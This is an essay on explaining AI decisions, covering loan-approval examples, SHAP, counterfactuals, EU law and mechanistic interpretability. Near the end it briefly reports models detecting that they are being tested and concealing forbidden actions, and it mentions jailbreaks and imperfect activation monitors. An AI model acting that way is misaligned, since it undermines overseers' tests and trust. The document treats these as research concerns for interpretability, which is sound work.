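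These questions can have different answers. Suppose another bank's AI model refuses Omar because of his postcode. His postcode explains the output, but it doesn't explain why many people in his area fail to repay their loans, since an address doesn't by itself make anyone default. It doesn't justify the refusal either, if the law or the bank's own policy forbids judging people by their address. Omar may have large debts that would have justified a refusal, but if the AI model didn't use them, they don't explain its output.

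Claims about what caused an AI model's output are easier to test than most causal claims. We can't repeat Alice's trip without the sun, but anyone with access to the model can change one input and run it again.

### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision, whatever her other characteristics are, and that contains nothing superfluous. Priya's approval has two:

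- She has a high income and no debt.
- She has a guarantor.

Her income alone is not a sufficient reason, because the AI model refuses people with a high income, debts and no guarantor.

Hempel asked for this kind of guarantee. The loan rule serves as the law, Priya's characteristics are the circumstances, and the approval follows from both. The ban on superfluous characteristics works like Strevens's procedure, which removes every premise that a derivation doesn't need. The ban would also keep the hex out of an explanation of why salt dissolved.

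We can instead ask what would have reversed the decision. Taking away Priya's guarantor is not enough, since she would still have a high income and no debt. There are two minimal changes, meaning changes that reverse the decision and have no smaller part that would do so:

- She has no guarantor and a low income.
- She has no guarantor and is in debt.

These match the pairs that Halpern's 2015 definition counted as causes of Alice's tan, "Rome and the salon" and "the sun and the salon". They show what would have been different, as Woodward requires.

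*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the list of sufficient reasons and the list of minimal changes determine each other. A minimal change that reverses the approval must remove at least one characteristic from every sufficient reason. Priya's two reasons are (1) the guarantor and (2) the income together with the freedom from debt, so a minimal change removes the guarantor and either the income or the freedom from debt. Likewise, a set of characteristics guarantees approval only if every minimal change would remove at least one of them. The guarantor is in both minimal changes, so it is enough alone. Without the guarantor, approval requires both the income and the freedom from debt, because each is in only one of the changes.

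The two lists therefore contain the same characteristics but support different claims about them. The bank can truthfully tell Priya that her guarantor was a sufficient reason, but she would be wrong to conclude that she needed the guarantor.

Darwiche and Hirth avoid this misunderstanding by reserving "because" for decisions that have only one sufficient reason. Priya's guarantor is one sufficient reason for her loan approval, and her high income and lack of debt together are another, so on this definition she can't say that the AI model approved her because of either. But she can say that it would have approved her *even if* she had had no guarantor, *because* she has a high income and no debt. To test this sentence, we remove the guarantor, find the sufficient reasons for the new decision, and check that her high income and lack of debt are the only one. She can also say that it would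 have approved her even if she had been in debt, because she has a guarantor.

This is a useful convention for reports to customers, who can infer that the characteristics were enough for the decision and that changing any one would have reversed it. But it is too strict as an account of the English word "because". Schnieder's rules, for example, let us say that "(A and B) or C" is true because C is true, even when A and B are also true.

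Discrimination can also go unnoticed when a decision has several sufficient reasons. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. He would still have been admitted if only his sex or only his home town had been different, so an auditor who changes one characteristic at a time finds nothing wrong. But he would have been rejected if both had been different. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision depends on protected characteristics, here sex and home town, if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains at least one of them.

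Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result are enough to admit her, whatever town she comes from. But her grades and home town are a second sufficient reason, which proves that the college would make a biased decision about some other applicant.

### Shares of the credit

Many tools for explaining AI models give each characteristic a score. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To calculate them for Priya, we start from an applicant who meets none of the three conditions and whom the model refuses. We then add Priya's characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and credit whichever turns the refusal into an approval.

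| Order | What brings approval |
|---|---|
| Income, no debt, guarantor | No debt |
| Income, guarantor, no debt | Guarantor |
| No debt, income, guarantor | Income |
| No debt, guarantor, income | Guarantor |
| Guarantor, income, no debt | Guarantor |
| Guarantor, no debt, income | Guarantor |

Her income and her lack of debt each score 1/6, and the guarantor scores 2/3. The scores add up to 1, which is the whole difference between refusal and approval.

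None of the philosophical accounts of explanation matches this claim exactly. Each row relies on counterfactuals of Woodward's kind, but the scores average over all six rows. The scores are also contrastive, since they explain why the AI model approved Priya rather than refusing her as it would have refused the starting applicant. A different starting point gives different scores. If we instead compare Priya with an average over all possible applicants, where each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, the AI model approves 5/8 of them. The scores then become 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24, which add up to the remaining 3/8.

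Priya can't learn from the scores whether she needed her guarantor. A stricter rule, "approve if there is a guarantor and either a high income or no debt", gives the same scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 when the baseline is again an applicant who meets no condition. Without her guarantor, Priya would have lost the loan under the stricter rule but kept it under the original one.

### When scores mislead

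SHAP, the most widely used tool of this kind, compares an output with an average, as in the second calculation. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give simple cases in which this goes wrong. One is an AI model that predicts a number from two features:

| First feature | Second feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
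| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees the prediction, so the second is irrelevant. The average of the four predictions is 0.75. If we fix the first feature and then the second, the average rises by 0.25 to 1 and stays there. If we fix the second feature first, the average rises to 1.25, and fixing the first then lowers it by 0.25. The first feature's two contributions cancel out, so it scores 0, while the second feature scores 0.25.

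SHAP scores correctly measure how each feature moves the average, and a defender can say that nobody claimed they measure anything else. But anyone who reads a score of 0 as "this didn't matter" will be wrong about the only feature that could have changed the prediction.

The defence is weaker against a result in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026). On average, 47 percent of the input features that SHAP rated relevant for one network had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they couldn't influence the output.

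Létoffé and colleagues propose a correction that gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The first feature in their example then scores 1 and the second 0. Priya's scores are again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Létoffé and colleagues also compared the rankings from SHAP with those from their own tool, nuSHAP, on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises. They conclude that the two sets of results are essentially uncorrelated, which seems fair for the digits but too strong for the iris data.

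Exact answers are often impractical to compute. Exact Shapley values, for example, average over every set of features, and while three features form 8 sets, 30 form more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing them is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works.

Sufficient reasons are also harder to find than minimal changes, because we must rule out every exception to show that some characteristics guarantee a decision, but need only one example to show that a change reverses it. For decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, an algorithm can list all the minimal changes in polynomial time but not all the sufficient reasons, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). Darwiche and Hirth can compute a formula that covers every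 sufficient reason in time proportional to the size of a suitable logical circuit. But researchers must first convert the AI model into such a circuit, which they have done only for certain kinds of classifier.

For complex AI models, nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs. It treats characteristics as sufficient if every sampled input that shares them has the same output. This took about 49 seconds per case for the digits, compared with 281 for SHAP. But the result is a generalisation from observed cases, so an input outside the sample could refute it.

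### Telling a refused applicant what to change

Someone refused a loan may care less about scores than about getting the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling such people what changes to their data would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered a loan if that income had been £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. A bank can provide them without revealing how its AI model works.

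A single explanation of this kind may leave out a lot. Under Priya's rule, someone with a high income, debts and no guarantor could reverse a refusal by clearing the debts or finding a guarantor. If the bank mentions only the guarantor, the applicant may never learn that the debts counted against them, and so can't object if the bank's records of those debts are wrong. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals for similar reasons.

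*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates explanations that cite something present, whose absence would have changed the decision, from those that cite something absent, whose presence would have changed it. It calls the second kind "sufficient reasons", but Darwiche and Hirth use that phrase differently.

These counterfactuals describe the AI model, not what happens when an applicant acts on them. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs also loses their record of long employment, which the AI model may take into account. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who follows the bank's advice and is two years older by the time she has done so. If the AI model is complex, the change that would have won her the loan at her earlier age may no longer be enough. The bank told her the truth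 about its AI model, but to give reliable advice, the bank would also have to know what else changes when she follows it.

### Can an imitation explain?

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate an AI model. LIME, a popular tool, builds one around a single case by varying the input, recording the outputs and fitting a simple formula to them.

Imitating an AI model is not enough to explain it. If we vary Priya's characteristics one at a time, the AI model approves her every time, so "approve everyone" imitates it perfectly on those inputs but does not explain why she got the loan. A surrogate that predicts well on a bank's actual applicants can also mislead. If 50 of 1,000 applicants have a high income, no debt and no guarantor, the surrogate "approve anyone with a guarantor" agrees with the AI model about the other 950, but it wrongly implies that Priya would not have got the loan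 without her guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth regard LIME's results as approximations of sufficient reasons. These approximations can cite too few characteristics to guarantee the decision, or more than are needed.

A surrogate can match every past decision of an AI model and still be wrong about what caused each one. For example, a rule based on income can fit all the past decisions of a model that uses only postcodes.

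One can defend surrogates as idealisations, like the standard explanation of Boyle's law, which ignores collisions between molecules. A two-line rule that stands in for millions of parameters may leave out only what made no difference to this applicant. This is a good defence, but physicists have reasons for ignoring collisions besides the fact that Boyle's law fits the data. Someone who has only compared a surrogate's outputs with the AI model's on past applicants has no such reasons. They can get them by changing the inputs and running both again. If both respond alike to the changes that matter, the surrogate explains how the output depends on the inputs within that range. Whether the AI model contains anything like the surrogate's rule is a separate question about its internal parts.

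### Causality in disguise?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that the disagreement among all these methods has a single source. He sorts the field's questions into those about the data, those about how the AI model works and those about particular decisions, and argues that all of them are causal. In his view, researchers can't agree on what makes an explanation correct because they have neglected the true causal model, which would settle the question.

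Karimi supports this with two theorems. The first is that anyone who had the true causal model could answer all the questions completely and accurately, since the model fixes what we would observe, what interventions would do and what would have happened otherwise. The second is that any other causal model gets at least one of the questions wrong. But to prove the second, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one question, which is very nearly the conclusion. He also defines a complete and accurate answer as one that matches the true causal model. He replies that the theorems describe an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics. That is reasonable, but on that reading the theorems can't persuade someone who doubts that every good explanation is causal.

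Such doubts arise even for Priya. She meets the condition "(A and B) or C" because she has a guarantor. This "because" is non-causal, in Schnieder's sense. The causal part is that the computer approves anyone who meets the condition.

Karimi's distinction between the world's causal model and the AI model's seems more useful than the theorems. A neural network has its own causal model, whose variables are its layers and outputs, and its developers have all the equations. So we can explain why the model refused a loan without knowing why people default. We do need to know about the world to explain why most successful applicants are men, which is one of Karimi's examples, or to advise someone who is thinking of changing jobs. Karimi accepts that scores based on correlations may be enough to spot biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on what people want to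 do with the explanation.

### What the law requires

When Wachter and colleagues made their proposal in 2017, they wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR does contain such a right.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court then asked what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

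The Court of Justice answered that people subject to automated decisions of this kind can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the process even if it is complex. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

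The Court also allows counterfactual information as one way of meeting the standard, but does not require it. Its judgment says that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that this could be appropriate. Customers must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a single counterfactual about a guarantor wouldn't tell them that. The Court didn't discuss surrogates, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out one that merely reproduces a company's past decisions.

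For loans, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points to another EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles applicants to a clear explanation of how a lender assessed them. Górski argues that technical explanations don't meet this need. People can do little with a list of weights, and nobody expects a judge to justify a ruling by describing which of their neurons fired. In Górski's view, the bank should instead give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that leads from them to the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with a similar point from 2017, that even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest the decision.

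Górski is right that applicants need a justification, but a justification can't replace an explanation of the output. Omar's bank could send him a letter that justifies the refusal by citing his debts and its lending policy, even though its AI model rejected him because of his postcode. Every statement in the letter might be true, and Omar still wouldn't know that he needed to contest the use of his postcode.

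## What must be shown to explain how an AI model works inside?

Omar's bank can find out whether his postcode caused the refusal by changing the postcode and running the AI model again. This test doesn't show how the model gets from the postcode to the refusal, because two models can make the same decision about every applicant and still work differently inside.

Many AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers or replace some of them while it runs. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses such experiments to work out how a network produces its outputs, much as biologists explain a nerve's electrical pulse by what its ion channels do.

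### Three claims about refusing

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a bomb. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to separate three kinds of claim, following a classification by Judea Pearl:

- Association: certain activations go together with refusing.
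- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: changing them would have altered the answer to this particular prompt.

To support the association, researchers collect prompts, record which ones the model refuses, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict refusals from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about whether the model will refuse. But the model may not use that information. The activations might track violent words in the prompt, and those words might cause the refusal through a separate mechanism, just as falling air pressure both lowers the barometer reading and brings the storm.

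To support the intervention claim, researchers have to change the activations, often by copying them from another run, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Suppose some measure of the model's tendency to refuse is 5 for a dangerous request and 1 for a harmless version of it. If copying a few activations from the dangerous run into the harmless one raises the measure to 4, those activations recover (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or three quarters, of the difference. This result covers only the prompts and changes that the researchers tried. It doesn't show that the same change would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).

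The experiment shows that these activations are enough to cause a refusal, but others may be enough too, so it also doesn't show that the researchers have found "the refusal mechanism". To find out whether the model needs these activations, researchers must disable them and see whether it stops refusing. But another part of the network may take over when they are disabled, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

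The counterfactual claim needs evidence about the individual case. Suppose a model complies with 100 jailbreak prompts, and a change to its activations makes it refuse 30 of them. The change affects refusals, but this count doesn't show whether it would have stopped the model from answering a given prompt. Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactuals as largely unverifiable in practice, because checking them requires a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed.

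This seems too pessimistic about the simplest cases. Once we fix the prompt and the random numbers the model uses to choose its words, the computation comes out the same every time, so we can run the prompt again with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what to change the activation to. We could set it to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. Each choice tests a different counterfactual and may give a different answer.

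Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind of claim its wording suggested. A claim that a model "encodes" a concept was two steps too strong if the paper had only trained a probe. Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5 percent went beyond their evidence, 41.1 percent by one step and 12.4 percent by two. The total fell to 47 percent without the cases that rested only on conventional verbs or on "the", as in "the circuit".

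Language models rated the strength of the claims and agreed only moderately. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study therefore measures how a reader might interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that the papers' findings are unreliable. One paper claimed more than its evidence supported, but several groups had replicated its results.

### Swapping one number in a loan network

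A claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm needs more than a successful change to its output. Researchers often test such claims by causal abstraction. A simple algorithm explains a network in this sense if, under a fixed translation between them, interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes the translation as two maps. One, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the algorithm into an intervention on the network. Ideally,

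τ(state of the network after ω(i)) = state of the algorithm after i.

In practice, most researchers compare only the final outputs.

The bank's loan rule shows how this works. The bank approves applicants who have a high income (A) and no debt (B), or who have a guarantor (C). There are at least two ways to compute this in steps:

- Two routes: work out D = A and B, then approve if D or C is true.
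- Two hurdles: work out F = A or C, and G = B or C, then approve if F and G are both true.

These algorithms agree about all eight possible applicants, so no test on ordinary inputs can tell them apart. A small network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, between its inputs and its output. The activation of h₁ is A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and the activation of h₂ is C. The network approves an applicant if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5. The natural hypothesis is that the network uses the two-route algorithm, with h₁ as D.

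We can test this with an interchange intervention, which gives one applicant's run a value from another's:

1. Run the network on Tom, who has a high income, debts and no guarantor. Both neurons are at 0, so it refuses him.
2. Run it on Una, who has a high income, no debt and no guarantor. For her, h₁ is 1.
3. Run it on Tom again, but replace his h₁ with Una's. The sum is now 1 + 0, so the network approves.
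4. Do the same in the algorithm. If we give Tom Una's value of D, which is 1, then "D or C" is true and the algorithm approves too.

The network and the algorithm give the same output for this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which their outputs match. With eight applicants there are 8 × 8 = 64 swaps, and this network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

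A second network computes the two hurdles. One neuron, f, is at 1 if A or C is true and otherwise at 0, and the other, g, does the same for B or C. The network approves if f + g is greater than 1.5. If we treat g as D, the scores are much lower:

| What we swap | Agreement on all 64 swaps | Agreement on the 12 swaps that should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ in the two-route network | 64 | 12 |
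| g in the two-hurdle network | 44 | 4 |
| Nothing, in either network | 52 | 0 |

The test can therefore distinguish two networks that make identical decisions. But most swaps shouldn't change the decision, so even leaving the network alone scores 81 percent, as the last row shows. This means a high score tells us little unless we know what a useless hypothesis would have scored.

Real networks can spread a variable over many neurons. For example, a network might store the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂ instead of h₁ and h₂ themselves. Neither new neuron equals D, but half their sum does. A method called distributed alignment search looks for such combinations. It applies a reversible transformation to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers and transforms them back. It adjusts the transformation to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible.

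### Forty-five thousand interpretations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether an algorithm that passes such tests is the only one that does, as researchers who find one may assume. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 (the XOR task). They then tried both of the field's main strategies.

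Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to explain a network. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still do the task when everything else has been removed, and then interpreted the circuits' neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they chose an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two strategies produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

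One reason for these numbers is that neurons don't come labelled. A neuron that adds two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count everything above 0.5 as "true", it computes "or", and if we count everything above 1.5 as "true", it computes "and". Networks can also do the same job twice. Suppose a bank's network contains all four neurons from the two loan networks and approves if

2h₁ + 2h₂ + f + g > 1.5.

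If we delete f and g, the rest still makes every decision correctly, using the two-route algorithm. If we delete h₁ and h₂ instead, the rest still makes every decision correctly, but uses the two-hurdle algorithm. Someone who found only one of these circuits would have only half the explanation, even though that circuit gets every decision right.

Here, the two explanations describe parts that both exist, like the two causes of Alice's tan. An interchange intervention on the whole network would show that neither explanation is complete. If we set Una's h₁ to 0, the two-route algorithm refuses her, but the network still approves her because of f and g. The 159 translations for XOR are harder to dismiss this way because they passed the interchange test on the whole network.

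Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect translations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

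These are toy networks, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears in those models. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction says nothing about how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. The proof covers interventions that use values from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

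1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute what the algorithm would do with that input, then set the activations to values that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The translation then does the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

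The result doesn't apply to the two-hurdle loan network, because that network violates the second assumption. Both neurons are 1 for Una, who has a high income and no debt, and for an applicant whose only asset is a guarantor. The two-route algorithm treats these applicants differently when we set D to 0, but the neurons don't distinguish them, so no translation of the neurons can achieve a perfect score. Large networks usually keep much more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, untrained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) almost certainly preserve all of it.

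They also showed that a computer can find such translations in practice. One task was to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Using a flexible, non-linear translation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have been using the algorithm.

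On another task, comparing pairs of number lists for equality, an untrained network scored over 80 percent. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which build each new number by adding up multiples of the activations, the trained network matched the algorithm well in early layers and badly in the third. With non-linear translations, the difference between layers disappeared. A conclusion about where the network stored a variable, if based on the linear result, would therefore depend on the type of translation.

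The flexible translations had limits. One algorithm for the equality task scored only about 50 percent with every kind of translation, probably because the computer's search wasn't powerful enough. The score was also low in the task about Juana and Kristi when the test used names that weren't used to fit the translation. Testing on new names therefore gives some protection, but ordinary tests on new sentences with familiar names do not.

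Researchers often ask a language model to describe what makes a part of a network active, then score how well the description predicts that part's activity. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that these scores can also be high for random structure.

### What can researchers do about it?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear translations, though these can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, scores from linear translations rose roughly in step with a language model's ability to do the task, while scores from flexible ones were nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information non-linearly.

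The restriction is also hard to justify in general. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they can't make the intuition precise. The experiments therefore test the algorithm only together with an assumption about how networks store information, much as Kitcher's count of patterns depended on banning artificial predicates.

Some researchers now think that the strictest translation, one neuron at a time, may often work. The field had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, attributes the problem to ordinary and mostly fixable faults in early networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version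 with an improved design and the same training data. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons can be described concisely and their activity can be predicted. If this holds up, researchers will have much less freedom to invent translations. But predicting when a neuron is active only establishes an association, and researchers will still have to show how thousands of describable neurons combine to produce one refusal.

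Another reply is to accept that the evidence fits a class of explanations and to claim only what they all share. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, new kinds of intervention can narrow the class of explanations. How narrow it must be depends on the purpose. Finding the group of activations that matters may be enough to make a model refuse more often, but researchers may have to separate the individual variables to edit one fact without disturbing others.

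Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has rival formulations of mechanics that make the same predictions. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because those formulations make the same predictions for every experiment, whereas two explanations of a network may fit every experiment so far and still predict different responses to the next jailbreak. That difference would matter to anyone who relies on the model's refusals.

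A third proposal deals with sampling error. Nobody can try every swap on a language model, so reported scores are estimates. Asiaee asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions a score is meant to cover, and then attaches a guarantee to it. For a fixed number of tests, a standard bound says that to be 95 percent confident of an average score to within ±ε, we need at least

n = ln(40) ÷ (2ε²)

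tests. That is 738 tests for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of 1 point. The bound doesn't allow researchers to keep checking and stop when the score looks good, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid if they do. They can even concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to correct for it.

The guarantee applies only to the stated mixture of interventions. A score for swaps that replace each variable with probability 0.1 may not hold when the probability is 0.5. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the explanation is the only one, or whether the score came from the translation rather than the network. With enough tests, Asiaee's method would certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got from random networks.

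### A definition and a measure

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability should look for explanations with four features. They are model-level, meaning they concern the network itself and not the product built around it, and ontic, meaning they refer to things that really exist in the network. They are also causal-mechanistic, tracing the steps from input to output, and falsifiable. The claim "h₁ is D" meets all four requirements for the small loan network, but "the bank tends to refuse people in debt" doesn't trace any steps inside the network.

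Many of the rival explanations of XOR also seem to meet the definition. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore list virtues that make one explanation better than another. They draw these from four traditions:

- Bayesian accounts of how evidence supports a hypothesis.
- Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, which are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
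- David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts.
- The view, familiar from Hempel, that explanations should appeal to general laws.

Deutsch's criterion is the most relevant to this problem, because an explanation is very easy to vary if we can replace the algorithm with a completely different one, adjust the translation and still get a perfect score. But the list includes no rule for weighing one virtue against another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call for a clearer definition of simplicity.

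They think well of an attempt to measure understanding by the length of a proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved a lower bound on each one's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves such a bound without any understanding, but with four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who knows how the network works can cover many inputs with one argument, and so write a shorter proof. To verify the two-route loan network, for example, we don't need to check all eight applicants. If there is a guarantor, h₂ alone is enough for approval, and if there isn't, approval depends only on h₁.

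Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, using 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful understanding guaranteed higher accuracy. This method improves on measures of compression because the proof must be true of the network's actual weights, so a description gets no credit for being short if it is wrong.

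The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated from one step to the next, which weakened the guarantee. This problem may be much worse in large models. A proof about accuracy also needs a precise statement of the task. This is easy to give for picking the largest number but hard for refusing dangerous requests, because people disagree about which requests are dangerous.

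### Is usefulness enough?

A pragmatist can avoid much of this by asking only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the model. If two incompatible explanations both do so, we can use either. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a shift in this direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, with experiments to measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

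Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers were investigating whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which could make its behaviour in safety tests misleading. A simple difference between activations was enough for their purpose, so they didn't need a nearly complete account of the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. For years it had tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that complete accounts had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried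 to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

The team has had more success translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation pattern into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from that text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations apparently represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it.

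Such a text doesn't describe a mechanism, and it may not be true, because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. The two copies could in principle succeed with a text that misleads human readers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

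Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of tests is informative only if whatever produced it persists in new conditions. Probes that work well on familiar data often fail on unfamiliar data, and changes to a model's factual answers can disappear when someone rephrases the question. A pragmatist can reply by testing on more varied data, as Nanda's team presumably would anyway. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to use a monitor, but a monitor's success doesn't establish why the model refuses.

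Complete explanations are hard to give, but this is also a weaker argument for pragmatism than it may seem. Nobody could give the whole causal history of Lewis's car crash, yet citing the bald tyre helps to explain it. Likewise, researchers can truthfully say that a model refused a request because of certain activations without mapping the rest of the network. But they do have to show that changing those activations would have changed this answer, and not merely by disrupting the model.

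## Are an AI model's stated reasons an explanation of what it did?

The simplest way to look for the reason a language model gave an answer is to ask it, but the reason it states may not be the actual one. Suppose Omar's bank starts using a language model that reads each loan application and writes a recommendation. Its recommendation for Omar is, "I recommend refusing this loan because he has large debts." He does have large debts, which would justify a refusal, but they may not be why the model recommended one.

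### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson made a similar point about people in 1963, in the paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He held that someone who acts for a reason wants, or otherwise favours, acts of a certain kind, and believes that this act is of that kind. You flip a switch because you want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. But you can have such a desire and belief, and do the act, without doing it for that reason. Suppose you poison Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Each desire gives you a reason, and Davidson notes that you may be wrong about which one made you do it.

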